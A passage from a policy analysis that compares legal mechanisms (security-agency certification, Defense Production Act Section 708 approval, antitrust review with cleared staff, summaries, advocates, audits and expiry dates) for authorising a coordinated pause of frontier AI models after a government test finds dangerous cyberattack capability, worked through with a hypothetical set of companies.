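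A mistaken finding would probably stand for the full 90 days. Arden has the strongest reason to look for the error, since its model scored 82, but its engineers would need clearances and the test logs to find the stray password. Brook and Calder gain time from the mistake, and the Secretary has nobody outside the NSA to check the work. The NSA might catch its own error, and its testers are probably the best in the government, but they would have to look for it after their superiors had acted on the result.

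The threshold would probably stay at 60. A lower threshold looks safer to an official whose job is to prevent attacks, and nobody in this process is responsible for asking how it would affect Dunmore. If Arden's lawyers supplied the justification for 60, the Secretary would be depending on an interested company, as the Pentagon did in the AT&T case. The military exception would be even more of a problem, because the Secretary would be approving it for his own department as a customer.

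If subscribers sued, the result would depend on whether Congress had given the companies full immunity or an antitrust defense. Full immunity would end the case early, protecting the companies even if the pause had been unjustified, and the subscribers would never learn whether it was. With an antitrust defense, the companies would have to prove that they had followed secret terms. The state secrets privilege could keep them from using the evidence they needed, leaving them with less protection than they had been promised.

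### The sponsor and the Attorney General both approve

Double approval under Section 708 needs no new law if the reading above is right, but the President would have to make a finding about AI because his June 2026 determination concerned munitions makers. If the sponsor already has procedural rules, the statute's waiting periods total only 17 days, ten for consulting the antitrust agencies and seven for announcing a drafting meeting. A sponsor without rules would need another 30 days, or 60 if it could not claim urgency and had to take public comments before settling the text. The Pentagon may be able to use the FEMA rules it once concurred in.

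The nuclear fuel consortium took 203 days, which is a better guide than the minimum, and its plans of action took 329. Three laboratories could agree on a draft faster than a whole industry, but FEMA took 53 days just to publish a draft in 2020, even during a pandemic. The emergency shortcut would not help, because a finding that a model could take over power systems comes before any damage to them.

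The companies could solve much of this problem by seeking approval in advance for a standing agreement and a plan of action that fixes the test, the threshold and the 90-day limit. They could then stop on the same day a model crossed the threshold, because the approved plan would already cover the pause. If the plan left the threshold to be set later, each pause would need two new approvals, and a court might find that the companies had gone beyond what officials had approved.

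If the agreement were classified, the public would see only the Attorney General's finding and notices of meetings. Congress would have a copy, and the sponsor must notify it in writing before each meeting to carry out the agreement, so a committee could ask about the pause while it was in effect. Outsiders could sue over secrecy, and customers could bring antitrust suits. Dunmore might be able to challenge the approvals themselves under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Section 708 does not mention such suits.

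The Attorney General's test is well suited to judging the threshold. If a threshold of 75 would stop Arden's model but not Dunmore's, a less anticompetitive agreement would serve the same purpose, and the Attorney General must refuse the version with 60. His staff would have attended the drafting meetings, but they would also need to see the scores, and Dunmore could not point out the problem if the threshold were secret. Section 708 requires the Attorney General and the FTC to study whether agreements injure small businesses, but the Attorney General need only report once a year, by which time a 90-day pause could be long over.

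The test is much less useful against a mistaken finding. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General could easily take the danger as given and ask only about alternatives. He could end the agreement at once if someone told him about the password, but nothing in the procedure makes it likely that anyone would.

His test may even favor the military exception, because an agreement that lets the Pentagon keep buying a model restricts competition less than one that stops every sale. An antitrust lawyer therefore has no reason to object to the exception. The objection to it is about safety, and under this procedure the sponsor, which is also the customer, judges safety.

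In a suit like the subscribers', the companies would have a workable antitrust defense if the sponsor classified the evidence but published the terms. They could then use ordinary records to prove that a model had scored above the threshold and that they had released it within 90 days. An official has to start the process, so a certificate granted later would not cover anything the companies did on September 12.

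The Act protects companies better when they obey an order than when they join an agreement. Under Section 707, nobody is liable for damages for complying with an order issued under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The companies' lawyers might therefore prefer an order. But the Act's compulsory powers, which concern priority for contracts and the allocation of goods, probably do not allow an official to order a company to withhold a product from everyone.

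### An antitrust agency decides with cleared staff

In the remaining design, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division makes the decision, and the NSA or the nuclear agency supplies only the finding of danger. This needs a new law telling the Division to weigh the gain in safety against the loss of competition. The companies would submit their agreement, and the Division would publish a notice of its terms. The testers would hand over their results and logs as well as their conclusion. Cleared lawyers and technical staff would question the testers and hear from companies such as Dunmore. The Division would then publish its reasons and keep the secrets in a classified annex.

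Congress could borrow the timetable of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, under which the Commerce Secretary certifies export agreements between competitors if the Attorney General concurs. Officials normally have 90 days to decide, and cannot issue a certificate until 30 days after public notice. Thirty days is too long if attackers are already close, so the law could allow a provisional approval lasting perhaps two weeks, based on the finding alone. The Division would need its cleared staff in place beforehand, because a new Top Secret clearance takes longer on average than the whole process.

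The Division would be more likely to notice a mistaken finding, because people outside the testing agency would read the logs. But an antitrust lawyer could easily miss a default password, so the staff would have to include someone who has run such tests. The NSA could block the review by sending only its conclusion. The Division's enforcers might also reject a sound finding and allow the release of a dangerous model if they suspect that every request for cooperation is "moat-digging." A security agency is less likely to make that mistake, which is the best argument against giving the antitrust agency the final word.

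Dunmore would have its strongest position here, because it could read the proposed threshold and object before the Division decided. A good statute would also let it appeal to a court. The Division does not use the models to fight wars or collect intelligence, so it could ask plainly whether a model that attacks the wrong computers is any safer in military hands. It would still need the Pentagon's advice on what soldiers would lose, and the President could pressure the Division's leaders as he can any department's.

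The Division would also need to know whether the three laboratories had stopped. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed could report to it during a pause, and Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit them without coordinating with its rivals.

The companies would be well placed to defend themselves against subscribers' lawsuits, because the terms and reasons would be public and a judge could compare them with what the companies did. Congress could also copy the export law's compromise on lawsuits. People injured by a certified export agreement can recover their actual losses but not triple damages, and the court presumes that the certified conduct was lawful. This would give subscribers a remedy without exposing the companies to ruinous damages for conduct the Division had approved. But antitrust approval in any form leaves other risks. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders,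 export controls and state laws on frontier AI among them.

| | Security agency alone | Double approval under Section 708 | Antitrust Division with cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Needed | Probably not needed | Needed |
| Shortest time | Perhaps days | 17 days with rules in place, 47 to 77 without; the nuclear fuel agreement took 203 | 30 days on the export law's model, less with provisional approval |
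| What the public sees | Possibly nothing | Attorney General's finding and meeting notices; terms if unclassified | Terms and reasons, without the secret evidence |
| Who can challenge | Dunmore, before a deferential court | Anyone over secrecy; customers by antitrust suit; Dunmore perhaps | Dunmore by comment and appeal; customers by suit |
| Mistaken finding | Likely to last 90 days | Might surface, but nobody outside the sponsor has to check | Best chance of discovery, with some risk of rejecting a sound finding |
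| Threshold that hurts Dunmore | Likely to stay | Attorney General must reject it if he sees the scores | Dunmore can object beforehand |
| Military exception | Customer approves its own exception | Sponsor decides, and the competition test favors it | An agency that does not use the models decides |
| Subscribers' suit | Immunity, or a defense that may fail for lack of proof | Workable defense if the terms are public | Defense on a public record |

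### An unclassified summary

Any of these certifiers could publish an unclassified summary of the finding. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, an American judge in a criminal case can already let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, but only if the defendant can defend himself about as well with the summary as with the original. A pause could follow the same principle, with a summary that tells Dunmore enough to contest the threshold, including what the test measured, how the relevant models scored, how many attempts the testers made and whether anyone was defending the network. The summary could leave out the foreign intelligence service and the weakness in the power systems.

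If Dunmore saw the scores of 82 and 64, it could immediately argue that 75 was enough. The summary would probably not reveal the default password, since even honest testers would not know to mention it. A summary can also be so vague that it is nearly useless. When Truman proposed dropping the criminal oil case in 1953, he cited "factors" that nobody could challenge because he did not name them. Before the certifier publishes a summary, someone other than the official who wants the pause should therefore compare it with the secret file.

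### Cleared outside advocates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance inside the United States, and for most of its history its judges heard only from the government. Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of outside advocates who qualify for clearances, and it normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018 advocates argued that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages broke the law. Judge James Boasberg agreed on important points, and an appeals court upheld the core of his ruling the next year.

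An advocate in a pause case would argue for people who cannot see the file, such as Dunmore and the subscribers. This would help most before the Antitrust Division, which has no product or mission that depends on the answer. If the Defense Secretary certified alone, the advocate would be trying to persuade an official whose department is a customer. Section 708 offers a small opening without new legislation because it lets a sponsor set up advisory committees. These must include representatives of the public, some of whom could hold clearances.

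In British immigration cases that depend on secret evidence, a special advocate who has read the evidence may not discuss it with the person whose interests he or she represents. Under the same rule, Dunmore's engineers would have to brief their advocate on how such tests go wrong before the advocate opened the file. The government would also need a standing panel of security-cleared advocates, preferably including some who can read a test log, because a 90-day pause would leave no time to clear them.

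### Inspector general audits

Inspectors general audit federal departments from within, and they can read secret files and report to Congress. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general exposed the worst known failure of the surveillance court's process. He reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved the first application and three renewals without appointing an advocate. The inspector general then found errors in all 25 files from other cases that he could review, though the department later judged very few of those errors important.

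An audit of this kind would find the default password if the auditors had technical help. But the report on Page came more than three years after the first application, and by then a 90-day pause would be long over. Audits are better at making testers careful next time, and Congress could increase this effect by requiring one soon after every pause ends. They are weakest on intelligence matters, where a Pentagon certifier would need them most, because the Defense Secretary can stop his inspector general from auditing those matters, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

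### Short expiry

An early end date limits the damage from every failure. If the finding was wrong, subscribers go without a better chatbot for 90 days rather than the five years that Section 708 allows. Ninety days could still ruin a small company like Dunmore, and may be too short for power companies to repair their systems. A certifier therefore needs a way to extend a pause, but end dates tend to fail when they can be extended.

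Each order to surveil Page lasted up to 90 days, so the FBI had to justify the surveillance repeatedly. But the renewal applications repeated earlier errors and added ten new ones, for a total of 17. The deadlines did little good when the same people renewed the request, relying largely on what they had said before. Before extending a pause, the certifier should require a new test by people who did not run the old one, and ask again whether a narrower pause would be enough.

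A standing plan of action needs review before its five-year limit, because a fixed threshold soon catches more models as they improve. If models kept improving as fast as they have on the UK AI Security Institute's expert exercises, a 60 percent threshold that caught one dangerous Arden model this year could hold back every new model from all three companies by next year.
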